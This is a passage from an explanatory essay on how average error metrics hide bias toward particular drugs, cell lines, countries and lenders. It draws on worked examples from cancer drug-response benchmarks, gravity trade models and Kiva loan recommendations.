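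*Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) found that giving language models a person's earlier reviews generally improved how well their predictions matched the order of that person's ratings. But RMSE did not fall in three combinations of model and dataset, involving recipes and books. The paper suggests this happened because most ratings in these datasets are high, so always predicting a high score can give a lower RMSE than trying to work out what a person thinks. A team that looked only at RMSE might have stopped using the reviews.

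RMSE and MAE also hide whether predictions are too high or too low. In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), GPT-4.1 read fans' written comments about an experience and predicted the score each fan had given it. About 70% of almost 10,000 predictions were within one point. Of the rest, 86% were too low, and the underestimates dominated in the middle of the scale. A pull toward the average alone would not produce a strong slant there, so this looks more like a constant bias of the kind that affected Eli. The task is different, though, because the model had each fan's own account of the experience.

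Recent findings on less popular items concern recommendation and retrieval, so they don't directly measure errors in star ratings. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that off-the-shelf language models often favour popular items less than traditional recommenders do. Language models still show some of this tendency, however. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) asked them to identify similar users from Netflix data, and less popular films made up 40.0% of the items in wrong answers but only 15.4% of those in correct ones.

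## What does average error hide in drug-response prediction?

In the Netflix data, each film's average explains about 13% of the variance in ratings, and adding an offset for each user raises this to about 24%. By contrast, Bernett, Iversen and colleagues found in *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* (2026) that each drug's average alone explains 67.5% of the variance in CTRPv2, the largest public dataset of cancer drug tests. A model can therefore get a good global score by learning which drugs are strong and which are weak, even if it can't tell which cancers a drug works on.

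### Cell lines and IC50

Laboratories test a drug by exposing samples of a cell line to increasing concentrations and measuring the share of cells that survives each dose. Survival usually falls along an S-shaped curve, and the IC50 is the concentration that cuts it by half. A lower IC50 means a more potent drug. Researchers usually predict the natural logarithm of the IC50, written ln IC50, so a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in concentration.

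CTRPv2 holds about 400,000 of these curves for 886 cell lines and 545 compounds, over 80% of all possible pairs. But many IC50 values are extrapolations. In *The specification game*, Codicè, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) found that 62% of the IC50 values in GDSC, another large dataset, were above the highest dose tested. Bernett and colleagues discard values more than a factor of ten outside the tested range, which probably removes many pairs in which the drug barely worked.

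Drugs work at very different concentrations because they differ in how they act, how tightly they bind to their targets and how easily they enter cells. *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction* (Heo, 2026) reports that in GDSC2, the newer part of GDSC, the drugs' average ln IC50 ranges from −5.2 to 10.3. That is a factor of more than five million in concentration. For a single drug, a cell line's ln IC50 typically differs from the drug's average by only about 1.5, a factor of 4.5.

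Some of the variation in IC50 between drugs comes from the doses experimenters chose to test. When Codicè and colleagues predicted that each drug's IC50 would equal the highest dose tested, their predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with the measured values. This was slightly higher than the correlation any of their models achieved on drugs missing from the training data.

### How drug averages dominate a global score

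Let $B$ be the variance between drug averages and $W$ the variance of cell lines around their drug's average. The total variance is $B + W$. The usual global score in this field is either the correlation between predictions and observed values or $R^2$, the share of variance explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{B + W}$$

On a fixed test set, $R^2$ and RMSE always rank models in the same order, because the denominator doesn't depend on the model. If a model predicts each drug's average every time, its mean squared error is $W$, so

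$$R^2 = \frac{B}{B+W}$$

and its correlation with the observed values is the square root of that.

The GDSC figures fit this formula well. Codicè and colleagues report a spread of 2.38 between drug averages and 0.72 between cell-line averages. They call these variances, but the figures are almost certainly standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 2.38 between drugs and Heo's 1.5 within a drug, the formula gives an $R^2$ of 0.72 and a correlation of 0.85. Codicè and colleagues also measured a correlation of 0.85 when they used drug averages as the predictions for cell lines missing from the training data.

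A global score can even be high when a model is wrong about every drug. Here are invented ln IC50 values for three drugs and three cell lines:

| | Cell line 1 | Cell line 2 | Cell line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, observed | −5 | −4 | −3 |
| Drug A, predicted | −3.5 | −4 | −4.5 |
| Drug B, observed | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drug B, predicted | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Drug C, observed | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Drug C, predicted | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

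All three drugs work best on cell line 1, but the model predicts that they work worst there. Its global correlation is still 0.93. The next table compares it with a model that predicts only drug averages, and with one that knows how each cell line deviates from the average but treats all drugs as equally potent:

| Model | RMSE | R² | Global correlation | Correlation within each drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
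| Drug averages only | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Correct drug averages, cell lines in reverse order | 1.22 | 0.87 | 0.93 | −1 |
| No drug averages, cell lines in correct order | 3.27 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1 |

The only model that could help choose patients for a drug scores worst on every global measure. The correlation of a constant prediction is undefined, but researchers count it as zero.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox: a relationship that holds within every group can disappear or reverse when someone pools the groups. Heo shows how the pooling works by splitting the global correlation into two parts:

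$$r_{\text{global}} = \omega_b\, r_{\text{between}} + \omega_w\, r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ compares predicted and observed drug averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ compares deviations from those averages. The weights depend on how much the values vary between and within drugs. For the model with reversed cell lines, the weights are 0.96 and 0.03, so its perfect drug averages add 0.96 to the correlation and its reversed deviations subtract only 0.03.

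Predicting drug averages also creates a signed bias for individual cell lines. Some cell lines are vulnerable to most drugs, so their predicted IC50 values are nearly always too high. Cell-line averages in GDSC have a spread of 0.72, so a typical cell line's predictions would be off by a factor of about two in the same direction, averaged over drugs. The same kind of error affected Eli's film ratings.

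### What DrEval found

Bernett and colleagues built DrEval, a software pipeline for testing drug-response models under the same conditions. It refits the raw survival data from different laboratories with one method and tunes simple baselines as carefully as complex models. It also uses ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. The researchers trained the models on CTRPv2 and compared them with predictors that use nothing but averages:

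| Prediction for each pair | R² on CTRPv2 |
|---|---|
| Overall average | 0.000 |
| Average for the cell line's tissue | 0.025 |
| Average for the cell line | 0.060 |
| Average for the drug | 0.675 |
| Drug and cell-line effects combined | 0.736 |

The last of these is a mean-effects predictor. About half of the models that Bernett and colleagues tested were not significantly better than this.

One of the better models was DIPK, a deep neural network that uses a cell line's gene activity and the drug's molecular structure. On a test set of random pairs, DIPK had a correlation of 0.91 over all pairs and 0.89 within each cell line, but only 0.56 within each drug. The correlation within a cell line stays high because it still compares strong drugs with weak ones. $R^2$ can't exceed the square of the overall correlation, about 0.83, so DIPK explains at most about 35% of the variance that the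 mean-effects predictor leaves unexplained.

Bernett and colleagues measure this remaining part with a normalised $R^2$. They subtract the mean-effects predictions from both the observed values and the model's predictions, then recalculate $R^2$. Subtracting the same amount from both leaves the errors unchanged and shrinks only the variance in the denominator, so the normalised $R^2$ ranks models exactly as RMSE does on the same test set. It mainly shows how small an improvement is compared with what was left to learn. Correlations calculated within each drug can rank models differently from RMSE.

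The result also depends on what the researchers hold out for testing:

| Held out | Practical use | Result in DrEval |
|---|---|---|
| Random drug–cell line pairs | Filling gaps in an incomplete screen | DIPK's correlation is 0.91 overall and 0.56 per drug |
| Whole cell lines | Choosing a treatment for a new patient | The models explain less than 20% of the remaining variance |
| Whole tissues | Trying an existing drug on another type of cancer | The models explain less than 8% of the remaining variance |
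| Whole drugs | Predicting the effect of a new drug | No model is significantly better than the mean-effects predictor |

For unseen cell lines, DIPK explained 11% of the variance left by the mean-effects predictor, and a random forest explained 19%. The mean-effects predictor has no average for an unseen cell line, so it uses the drug's average. The remaining variance therefore includes differences in how vulnerable cell lines are to drugs in general, and part of the random forest's 19% could come from predicting those differences alone.

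The ordinary scores hardly fell when the models had to predict for unseen tissues instead of unseen cell lines, because the drug averages were still available. But the random forest's normalised correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.29, which suggests that the models had relied partly on differences between tissues.

When whole drugs are held out, a model can't learn their average responses, which make the global score look good. Tran and Klau (2025), in *Drug response prediction*, show this on GDSC2, with 934 cell lines and 184 drugs. The best model had an RMSE of 0.93 on random pairs, 1.28 on unseen cell lines and about 2.49 on unseen drugs. For unseen drugs, a predictor that used only the cell line's average did almost as well, with an RMSE of 2.54.

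On unseen cell lines, the best model's RMSE was 16% lower than the baseline's. This is a reduction of about 29% in squared error, somewhat more than any model achieved in DrEval, although the datasets differ. The models learn something about the cells, but much less than a correlation of 0.9 suggests.

### The dyadic mean value works less well here

For random pairs, Tran and Klau use the dyadic mean value (DMV) as their baseline. The DMV includes only half of each offset. This matters more for drug response than for film ratings because drug offsets are very large.

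The CTRPv2 figures give a rough estimate of how much halving the drug and cell-line offsets matters. If the offsets simply add up, the DMV leaves unexplained the 0.264 of the variance that neither offset explains, plus a quarter of the 0.735 that they do explain. About 41% of the 0.448 total comes from halving the offsets, compared with 9% in the Netflix sample. A very potent drug can thus appear eccentric on an ordinary cell line, which makes the EAUC scores that Paz-Ruza and colleagues report for GDSC1 and CTRPv2 harder to interpret.

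### Do the models use the cell data at all?

Herbert, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Monotherapy cancer drug-blind response prediction is limited to intraclass generalization*, shuffled the response values before training. Shuffling each drug's values among the cell lines, which destroys the link between a cell line and its response but preserves the drug's average, reduced performance by only 10–15%. Shuffling each cell line's values among the drugs reduced it by 60–90%.

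In *Overcoming limitations in current measures of drug response*, Ovchinnikova, Born and colleagues (2024) replaced all the gene data with zeros, which didn't reduce the models' accuracy in predicting IC50 on GDSC. They then rescaled each drug's values to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that a model could no longer benefit from drug averages. After this change, models trained on many drugs at once largely failed, with or without the gene data.

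Ignoring gene data is a less serious flaw when the test set consists of random pairs. If a model was trained on a cell line's responses to a hundred drugs, those responses may contain most of the information that its gene data would provide. On random pairs, Tran and Klau's network had an RMSE only 4% lower with gene data than with labels that just identified the cell lines.

For a cell line with no known responses, the gene data are essential. Codicè and colleagues tested their model on unseen cell lines, first without information about the cells and then with protein and gene-activity data. The global correlation rose only from 0.85 to 0.87, but the correlation within each drug rose from 0 to 0.33. A team looking only at the global correlation might have discarded these data as nearly useless.

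### A better global score without better predictions for any drug

Heo used ridge regression to predict responses to GDSC2 drugs that were missing from the training data. Heo then added each drug's mechanism of action as an input, using 24 categories such as blocking a certain growth signal. The global correlation rose by 0.041, but the average correlation within each drug stayed at 0.645.

Ridge regression could hardly have produced any other result. Its prediction is the sum of a part that depends on the cell line and a part that depends on the drug:

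$$\hat y_{cd} = f(c) + g(d)$$

The mechanism changes $g(d)$, which moves all the predictions for a drug up or down by the same amount and leaves the cell lines in the same order. The experiment therefore shows that a global score can improve without any change in how a model ranks the cell lines for each drug, but it can't show that mechanisms are uninformative. Heo also tried a Transformer, a neural network that can combine the two kinds of information, but the mechanism labels improved its within-drug correlation only marginally.

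Using the mechanism to choose the training data worked much better. Heo trained models only on drugs with the same mechanism as the test drug, while still holding out the test drug itself:

| Mechanism | Drugs | Correlation per drug, trained on all drugs | Correlation per drug, trained on same mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR signalling | 7 | 0.425 | 0.799 |
| ERK MAPK signalling | 11 | 0.427 | 0.723 |
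| PI3K/mTOR signalling | 23 | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Apoptosis regulation | 13 | 0.524 | 0.515 |
| Genome integrity | 13 | 0.742 | 0.730 |

EGFR is a protein that tells cells to grow, and drugs that block it work better on cell lines in which its gene is mutated. The seven EGFR inhibitors make up 3% of the 233 drugs, so a model that minimises average error over all drugs gains far more from learning which cell lines are sensitive to drugs in general than from learning this effect. When Heo kept every drug in training but gave those with the same mechanism twenty times the weight, the correlation for EGFR inhibitors still rose to 0.655. Much of the problem was therefore their small weight in the average, as with the users who rated few films in the earlier example.

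Herbert and colleagues also got better results by training on one mechanism at a time. This held for all five mechanisms they tried, with as little as a tenth of the data. Heo's results for apoptosis and genome integrity suggest the gain isn't universal. The method also requires knowing the drug's mechanism and having data on enough similar drugs.

### A good per-drug score can be misleading too

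Heo's ridge model had a per-drug correlation of 0.645 before it received any information about the drugs. It ranked the cell lines the same way for every drug, which worked fairly well because some cell lines are vulnerable to almost every drug. A high correlation within each drug therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned which cell lines respond to that drug in particular.

In *Cancer biomarker discovery is improved by accounting for variability*, Geeleher, Cox and Huang (2016) compared 138 drugs on 714 cell lines and found that 3,597 of the 9,453 possible drug pairs had significantly correlated effects. In 99% of these correlated pairs, cell lines sensitive to one drug tended to be sensitive to the other. Even drugs with quite different mechanisms showed this pattern.

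Earlier research on cell lines suggested that PARP inhibitors, which interfere with DNA repair, would work on Ewing's sarcoma, a cancer that mostly affects the bones of young people. But a trial in patients whose standard chemotherapy had failed found no significant response. When Geeleher and colleagues controlled for each cell line's sensitivity to unrelated drugs, the association between the cancer's characteristic mutation and sensitivity to PARP inhibitors was no longer significant. The cell lines had probably looked promising because they were sensitive to drugs in general, whereas the trial patients' cancers had already survived chemotherapy.

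Subtracting both the drug and cell-line averages, as DrEval does for random pairs, removes this general sensitivity from the score. The average for an unseen cell line isn't known in advance, but an evaluator can still compute it from the test values and check how much of a model's success depends on it.

### How much could a perfect model explain?

Laboratories don't get exactly the same result twice, so even a perfect model would have some error. Heo estimates this limit on accuracy from nine drugs that appear in both GDSC1 and GDSC2. The correlation between the two sets of measurements, calculated separately for each drug, averaged 0.754 and ranged from 0.57 to 0.93.

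Heo treats 0.754 as a ceiling for the models, yet the EGFR inhibitors reached 0.799. One explanation is that the ceiling is an average over nine drugs, and some drugs give more reproducible results than others. But 0.754 is also too low as a limit on the correlation between predictions and measurements. Suppose each measurement is the true value plus independent noise, and true differences make up a share $\rho$ of the variance. Then

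$$\text{correlation of two measurements} = \rho \qquad \text{correlation of the true value and one measurement} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

A perfect prediction contains no noise, so it can correlate with a measurement more strongly than two noisy measurements correlate with each other. If $\rho$ is 0.754, a perfect model could reach a correlation of about 0.87, which limits $R^2$ within a drug to 0.754. About a quarter of the variation between cell lines would then be noise. DrEval's best result for unseen cell lines, 19%, should therefore be compared with roughly 75% rather than 100%. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different datasets.

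Tran and Klau found worse agreement when they compared repeated tests within GDSC2. Their concordance coefficient, which is stricter than correlation because it also penalises differences in level and spread, averaged 0.563 over nine drugs. Four drugs scored above 0.7, but three scored below 0.3, including one with almost no agreement at 0.013. If a model does badly on a drug like that, the cause may be inconsistent measurements.

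### Different weights, different winners

Most of these examples compare a global score with a correlation within drugs, but the best model can also depend on how squared error is averaged. Bisht and Agarwal (2026), in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, predicted how compounds change the activity of 12,995 genes in one cell line, THP-1. The test compounds had different core structures from those in training. The researchers scored six models by weighted mean squared error, using two sets of weights. One set gave less weight to genes whose activity varies a lot, and the other gave more weight to the genes that each compound affects.

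| Model | Rank when variable genes count less | Rank when affected genes count more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on molecular fingerprints | 1 | 5 |
| Deep network | 2 | 1 |
| Deep network with information on similar compounds | 3 | 2 |
| Linear model on chemical descriptors | 4 | 4 |
| Average response | 5 | 6 |
| Average of the most similar compounds | 6 | 3 |

The linear model on fingerprints, which encode a molecule's structure as a string of bits, fell from first place on the first metric to fifth on the second. The two deep networks did well on both, and the rank correlation is slightly positive at 0.2, so Bisht and Agarwal overstate the change when they describe the two rankings as almost reversed. The differences between models were small. On the second metric, the best model scored 0.498 and the linear model scored 0.513.

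The change in which model performs best is still informative. A model whose predictions stay close to typical values can score well when the metric mostly weights ordinary variation, but fall behind when it gives more weight to a compound's unusual effects. The study concerns gene activity rather than IC50, so it doesn't show how often this happens in tests of cell survival.

### The same recommendation for every patient

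A model can score well on ranking drugs within each cell line without distinguishing between patients. Codicè and colleagues predicted only drug averages, which rank the drugs in the same order for every patient, and still got an average correlation within each cell line of about 0.88. *Pre-Training on In Vitro and Fine-Tuning on Patient-Derived Data* (2022) uses this correlation as its measure for precision medicine, where an oncologist usually has one patient and several possible drugs.

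Ovchinnikova and colleagues found the same problem in organoids, miniature tumours grown from patients' cells. They examined the effects of 26 drugs on 43 organoids from patients with pancreatic cancer. Ranked by overall effect, bortezomib came first in almost every organoid, and disulfiram came second in nearly 80% of them. A model that recommended bortezomib to everybody would usually be right by this standard without personalising anything.

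A drug with a low IC50 might not be a good choice for a patient, because IC50 doesn't account for harm to healthy tissue. A drug that kills cancer cells at a tiny concentration may be just as toxic to healthy ones, while another drug may be safe at a thousand times the dose. *Gene expression based inference of cancer drug sensitivity* acknowledges that Precily, a model that uses gene activity, captured differences between drugs reasonably well but had "suboptimal" correlations for individual drugs.

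Ovchinnikova and colleagues recommend predicting how much better or worse a drug works on a patient's cells than it does on average, measured in standard deviations. By this measure, different organoids had different best drugs. The measure shows who responds unusually well to a drug, but it isn't enough to choose a treatment, because a drug that works two standard deviations better than usual may still be too weak to help, and one with an average effect may be enough.

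They also report that simple linear models, trained separately for each drug, predicted these relative responses well, with correlations of up to about 0.93. This is encouraging, but the models used around 350 genes per drug and were trained on only 43 organoids. Correlations from much larger datasets are far lower, so the finding needs replication.

### From cell lines to patients

Cell lines have adapted to life in a laboratory and lack the blood supply, immune cells and surrounding tissue of a tumour. Models already perform worse on data from another laboratory. Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Community Drug Response Prediction Models*, found substantial drops in performance when they trained six models on one dataset and tested them on another. The models tested in DrEval did even worse on cells taken from leukaemia patients and on breast tumours grown in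 mice, although some beat the mean-effects predictor on the breast tumours.

According to *Paper published in Nature Communications*, a university news item from BIONETS about DrEval, there were over 100 papers on such models in 2025, and rigorous evaluation found "none that actually works". The experiments don't support a claim that broad, because DrEval includes only three models from the literature, and Bernett and colleagues acknowledge that their limited search for good settings may have put deep networks at a disadvantage.

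They also did not check whether the models are less accurate for cell lines from people of a certain ancestry, sex or age. Ancestry in particular is worth checking because few of the cell lines come from people of African ancestry. *Inferred Ancestral Origin of Cancer Cell Lines Associates with Differential Drug Response* (Nguyen, Ohnmacht and colleagues, 2021) estimated the ancestry of about 1,000 GDSC cell lines from their DNA and classified 63.1% as European, 25.0% as East Asian and only 5.7% as African. *Computational estimation of quality and clinical relevance of cancer cell lines* separately estimates that almost 92% of the cell lines across two large collections are European or East Asian.

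Nguyen and colleagues compared Asian and European cell lines with the same type of cancer and found 59 differences in drug response. The evidence is weak, because they accepted a false discovery rate of up to 20%. Of the 16 differences they could check in the CTRP dataset, only 11 went in the same direction, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in ten. The differences also don't show that a model predicts less accurately for one group, because a model that had learned them could be equally accurate for both.

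A global error metric would be a poor way to detect less accurate predictions for the African cell lines. If every cell line had the same number of test pairs and the same mean squared error, doubling that error for the African cell lines would raise global RMSE by less than 3%.

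## What does average error hide in trade and microloan prediction?

Drug-response models can get good global scores because drugs differ so much in potency. Trade models can too, because both exporters and importers range from tiny islands to the United States and China. Apfel, Breinlich and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-sample gravity predictions and trade policy counterfactuals* that even a basic model, based on little more than the size of two economies and the distance between them, often explains 70–80% of the variation in trade flows. Such a model can still be badly wrong about particular trading partners.

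### The gravity model

Economists call this the gravity model because trade, like the attraction between two masses, increases with size and decreases with distance. If $\hat X_{ij}$ is the predicted value of exports from country $i$ to country $j$, then

$$\hat X_{ij} = \exp(\alpha + \beta_1 \ln \text{GDP}_i + \beta_2 \ln \text{GDP}_j + \beta_3 \ln \text{distance}_{ij})$$

*Structural gravity and fixed effects* (Fally, 2015) estimates the distance coefficient at −0.818 in one version of the model, so doubling the distance between two countries cuts their trade by about 43%.

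Newer versions replace the two GDP terms with a separate number for every exporter and every importer, known as fixed effects:

$$\hat X_{ij} = \exp(e_i + m_j + \beta \ln \text{distance}_{ij})$$

The exporter effect $e_i$ captures whatever raises or lowers all of a country's exports alike, and the importer effect $m_j$ does the same for imports. On a logarithmic scale, the model is a mean-effects predictor with a correction for distance. With several years of data, economists often add an effect for each pair of countries. This has no real counterpart in film ratings, because most people rate a film only once.

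### The trade test and its units

Paz-Ruza and colleagues tested for eccentricity bias on the International Monetary Fund's Direction of Trade Statistics, with 233 economies on each side. Their sample had 16,776 pairs, about 31% of those possible. Each exporter had 72 trading partners on average, so a test set with a tenth of the pairs would have about seven per exporter.

An error of 1 represents different amounts of money on different scales. Economists often predict the logarithm of trade because flows range from thousands of dollars to hundreds of billions. For a flow of $1 billion, an error of 1 would mean predicting $2.7 billion or $370 million in natural logarithms, and $10 billion or $100 million in base-ten logarithms.

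The choice of scale also determines whose errors dominate the average. Take two invented flows:

| Actual flow | Predicted | Error in dollars | Error in natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $550 billion | $50 billion | 0.10 |
| $10 million | $100 million | $90 million | 2.30 |

The squared error on the large flow is about 300,000 times that on the small flow when measured in dollars, but the squared error on the small flow is almost 600 times as large when measured in logarithms. A low RMSE in dollars therefore provides almost no information about accuracy for small economies, where predictions could be off by a factor of ten.

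The preprint by Paz-Ruza and colleagues reports an impossible trade result for matrix factorisation, with an RMSE of 1.005 and an MAE of 2.111. On any scale, MAE can't exceed RMSE for the same test pairs, because the squared RMSE equals the squared MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors. If the RMSE is correct, the MAE is at most 1.005, and if the MAE is correct, the RMSE is at least 2.111. In natural logarithms, the typical error would be a factor of 2.7 or less in the first case and about 8 in the second. The paper later appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, where readers can check the figures before citing the trade result.

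The dyadic mean value (DMV) also identifies unusual trade flows poorly. Suppose flows average $10 million overall, and both an exporter and an importer average $1 billion. The DMV is then $1 billion. A gravity model multiplies the two countries' effects, so it raises the $10 million average by a factor of 100 for each country and predicts $100 billion. If the countries do trade $100 billion, the flow looks extremely eccentric compared with the DMV, even though the countries' sizes explain it completely.

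The opposite happens with two small economies. If both average $100,000, the DMV is $100,000, but the gravity model predicts $1,000. A high EAUC on trade data might therefore mean that a model has failed to combine the countries' sizes properly, not that it has missed an unusual relationship between them. Measuring eccentricity from a gravity prediction would distinguish these two failures.

### How Poisson estimation preserves each country's total

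Economists now usually fit gravity models by Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, a method borrowed from the statistics of counts. It chooses the effects that maximise

$$\sum_{i,j} \left( X_{ij} \ln \hat X_{ij} - \hat X_{ij} \right)$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the observed flow. Trade doesn't have to follow a Poisson distribution for this to work.

Consider what happens if we raise one exporter's effect by a tiny amount $\delta$. All of that country's predictions grow by a fraction $\delta$. The first part of the sum rises by $\delta$ times the country's observed exports, while the part we subtract rises by $\delta$ times its predicted exports. At the maximum, these changes must cancel, so

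$$\sum_j \hat X_{ij} = \sum_j X_{ij}$$

The same argument works for each importer, so for every country in the sample, predicted exports add up to observed exports and predicted imports add up to observed imports. Arvis and Shepherd (2013), in *The Poisson quasi-maximum likelihood estimator*, give this as a reason to prefer the method, and Fally proves that no other estimator of the same general type has this property.

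The guarantee applies only to groups that have their own effect in the model. *Gravity models of networks* (2021) works out the conditions for a simpler Poisson model without separate country effects. In that model, the predicted overall total must still match the observed total, but the predicted totals for individual countries may not.

Here is an invented example of trade flows, in billions of dollars, between three exporters and three importers. Each cell shows the observed flow, then the prediction of a Poisson model with exporter and importer effects but no distance term.

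| Exporter | To X | To Y | To Z | Observed total | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 / 50 | 20 / 30 | 20 / 20 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 10 / 25 | 30 / 15 | 10 / 10 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 30 / 25 | 10 / 15 | 10 / 10 | 50 | 50 |

The totals for X, Y and Z also match, at 100, 60 and 40. None of the six countries has signed bias, so an official in B who checked only total exports would see no error. Yet the model predicts half of what B actually sells to Y and two and a half times what B sells to X.

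The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the model. Suppose we withhold B's exports to Y as a test case and refit the model to the other eight flows. B's errors on its two remaining partners still cancel, but the model now predicts exports of 5 to Y when the true value is 30, so B's signed bias on the test data is −25.

### When large countries look too large

Other estimation methods can leave a signed bias even on the training data. Ordinary least squares, applied to the logarithms of trade flows, makes each country's errors add up to zero in logarithms rather than in dollars. Suppose a country exports $1 million to one partner and $100 million to another, but the model treats both partners as identical and predicts $10 million for each. One prediction is ten times too high and the other ten times too low, so the logarithmic errors cancel, but the predicted total is $20 million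 while the true total is $101 million.

Fally measured this effect on data from 94 countries, including what each country sold at home. Least squares on logarithms tended to predict too much total output for large economies and too little for small ones. The regression of this bias on country size gives the following pattern:

| Estimation method | Change in predicted output relative to observed output when a country is ten times larger |
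|---|---|
| Least squares on logarithms | 5.5 times as high |
| Gamma pseudo-maximum likelihood | 3.5 times as high |
| Least squares on dollar values | 15% lower |
| Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood | No change |

The gamma method is related to the Poisson method but gives small flows more weight. All four models included the same exporter and importer effects and the same data on distance, borders, language and colonial history, so the bias comes from the estimation method, not from missing data on small countries.

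This is the clearest evidence that trade models can systematically favour countries of a certain size, but it concerns how well the models fit known flows, not how well they forecast new ones. Fally found similar results when he compared countries by income per head, though he attributed the pattern to market size.

### Errors on single partners

The Poisson method's predictions for individual partners can be far off even though its totals match, and some economists study those errors. Phillips and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring and Understanding Unexplained Trade*, looked for signs that firms were sending goods through third countries to avoid tariffs or sanctions. A Chinese manufacturer might, for example, ship a product to Vietnam, relabel it there and export it to the United States as Vietnamese.

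Poisson gravity models of fourteen manufacturing sectors, fitted separately for 1995–2009 and 2010–2022 with effects for every exporter and importer in every year, explained almost all of the variation in trade. Even so, actual exports from China to Vietnam and Cambodia increasingly exceeded the predictions, while those to Mexico and Canada did not. Trade between Russia and some of its neighbours was also well above predicted levels.

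These errors persist for years in particular country pairs, so they aren't just noise. Tariff evasion could explain them, but so could legal rerouting or some other omitted factor. The researchers deliberately left out effects for country pairs, which would have absorbed much of what they wanted to find.

Judging by the median error, most flows were smaller than predicted, and the gap grew over the period. The Poisson method makes each exporter's errors cancel within a sector and year, so many modest overestimates offset a smaller number of large underestimates. Neither the countries' totals nor the models' excellent overall fit would reveal this pattern.

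Phillips and Ahmad also tested whether the partners' characteristics could predict the errors. Trade tended to fall further below the prediction when only one partner was under international sanctions. The combination of the two countries' levels of development did little to predict the errors.

That last result cannot show that gravity models treat rich and poor countries equally. The exporter and importer effects force each country's errors to cancel, so a country's wealth can hardly predict their average. The test also measures the direction of the errors, not their size. The result would be the same if errors for poor countries were twice as large as those for rich ones, as long as overestimates and underestimates balanced.

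### Choosing a model for the total or for each partner

Whether errors on single partners matter depends on the use of the predictions. Economists often want to know how much a trade agreement increased trade among its members. They can predict what each pair would have traded without the agreement and compare the totals:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \frac{\text{total observed trade with the agreement}}{\text{total predicted trade without it}}$$

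Take two pairs that would each have traded $100 million without an agreement and trade $120 million with it. The true effect is an increase of 20%. Here are the predictions of two invented models for trade without the agreement:

| | Prediction for each pair | MAE | Signed bias | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $150 million, $50 million | $50 million | 0 | +20% |
| Model 2 | $120 million, $110 million | $15 million | +$15 million | +4% |

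Model 1 gets the agreement's effect exactly right, even though its prediction for each pair is off by $50 million. Model 2 is much more accurate for each pair, but it hides most of the effect because its errors go in the same direction.

A country deciding where to promote its exports needs a good prediction for each trading partner. The International Trade Centre, an agency that helps developing countries export, has a tool for identifying promising markets and products. In that use, an error on one partner can't cancel an error on another.

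Apfel and colleagues found that the best model for trade data can depend on whether the goal is accuracy on average or accuracy for individual flows. They withheld part of a large trade dataset 1,000 times and compared how well gravity models and machine-learning methods predicted the withheld flows. The gravity model with exporter, importer and pair effects was hard to beat on average, but an ensemble of random forests, gradient boosting and a neural network could outperform it on individual flows. An analyst who chose a model for its average accuracy could therefore give a particular exporter advice based on the worse model for that exporter.

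### Lenders and loans on Kiva

Kiva is an online platform where people lend money without charging interest. Paz-Ruza and colleagues treated 4,005 lenders as users and 2,673 clusters of loans as items. Grouping the loans makes sense because lenders can fund a loan only until it reaches its target, so a new loan has little history for a model to learn from.

Here the trained models did well on RMSE but worse than random guessing on EAUC:

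| | RMSE | EAUC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | 0.405–0.472 | 0.440–0.469 |
| Random guessing | 1.111 | 0.408 |

Always predicting the DMV gives an RMSE of 0.413. The best trained model's mean squared error is only about 4% lower than this baseline's, and the worst model's is about 31% higher. In the Netflix contest, the winning entry's mean squared error was roughly 21% lower than the DMV's, though the two were measured on different samples of the ratings.

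The models therefore learned little about which loans a particular lender prefers beyond what the two averages already show. Even the 4% might come from using the full lender and loan offsets rather than from individual preferences. A team that compared its model only with random guessing would see RMSE fall by more than half and might conclude that the model had learned individual lenders' preferences.

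The EAUC results are harder to interpret. A score of 0.44 is high for a model that stays close to the averages. A model that always predicted the DMV could score 0.44 only if the most eccentric pair's value were 94% of the range away from its DMV. For pairs nearly that eccentric, a uniform random guess is off by only about half as much on average, so random guessing can get a better EAUC than the DMV predictor even though its mean squared error is about seven times as high.

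Pairs this unusual must be rare. If the random guesses are spread evenly, as they were on Netflix, an RMSE of 1.111 implies a range of at least 1.9, so a pair 94% of the range from its DMV has an eccentricity of at least 1.8. But the root mean square eccentricity, which equals the DMV predictor's RMSE, is only 0.413, so at most about 5% of the pairs can be that eccentric, and the true share may be far smaller. The gap between 0.408 and 0.440 could depend on a small number of loans and on how close the random guesses for them happened to be.

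If Kiva used such a model to choose which loans to show, a lender might never see an unusual loan that they would gladly fund. If the model's predictions for a cluster of loans were too low for every lender, fewer lenders across the whole platform would see those loans.

Nobody has shown that eccentricity bias in trade or microloan predictions harms countries or borrowers. The evidence for the bias in these areas comes from one study, which didn't measure harm. *Mitigating Bias in Online Microfinance Platforms* (2020) examines how quickly Kiva loans get funded, which could help measure harm, but it looks for bias in lenders' choices rather than in a model's predictions. Researchers would still have to check whether loans that a model underestimates take longer to fund once the model decides who sees them.

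## Does a lower global error mean less entity-level bias?

On Kiva, random guessing had a much higher RMSE than the trained models but a lower EAUC, so a lower RMSE does not guarantee less eccentricity bias. Paz-Ruza and colleagues go further and claim that the two metrics do not correlate.

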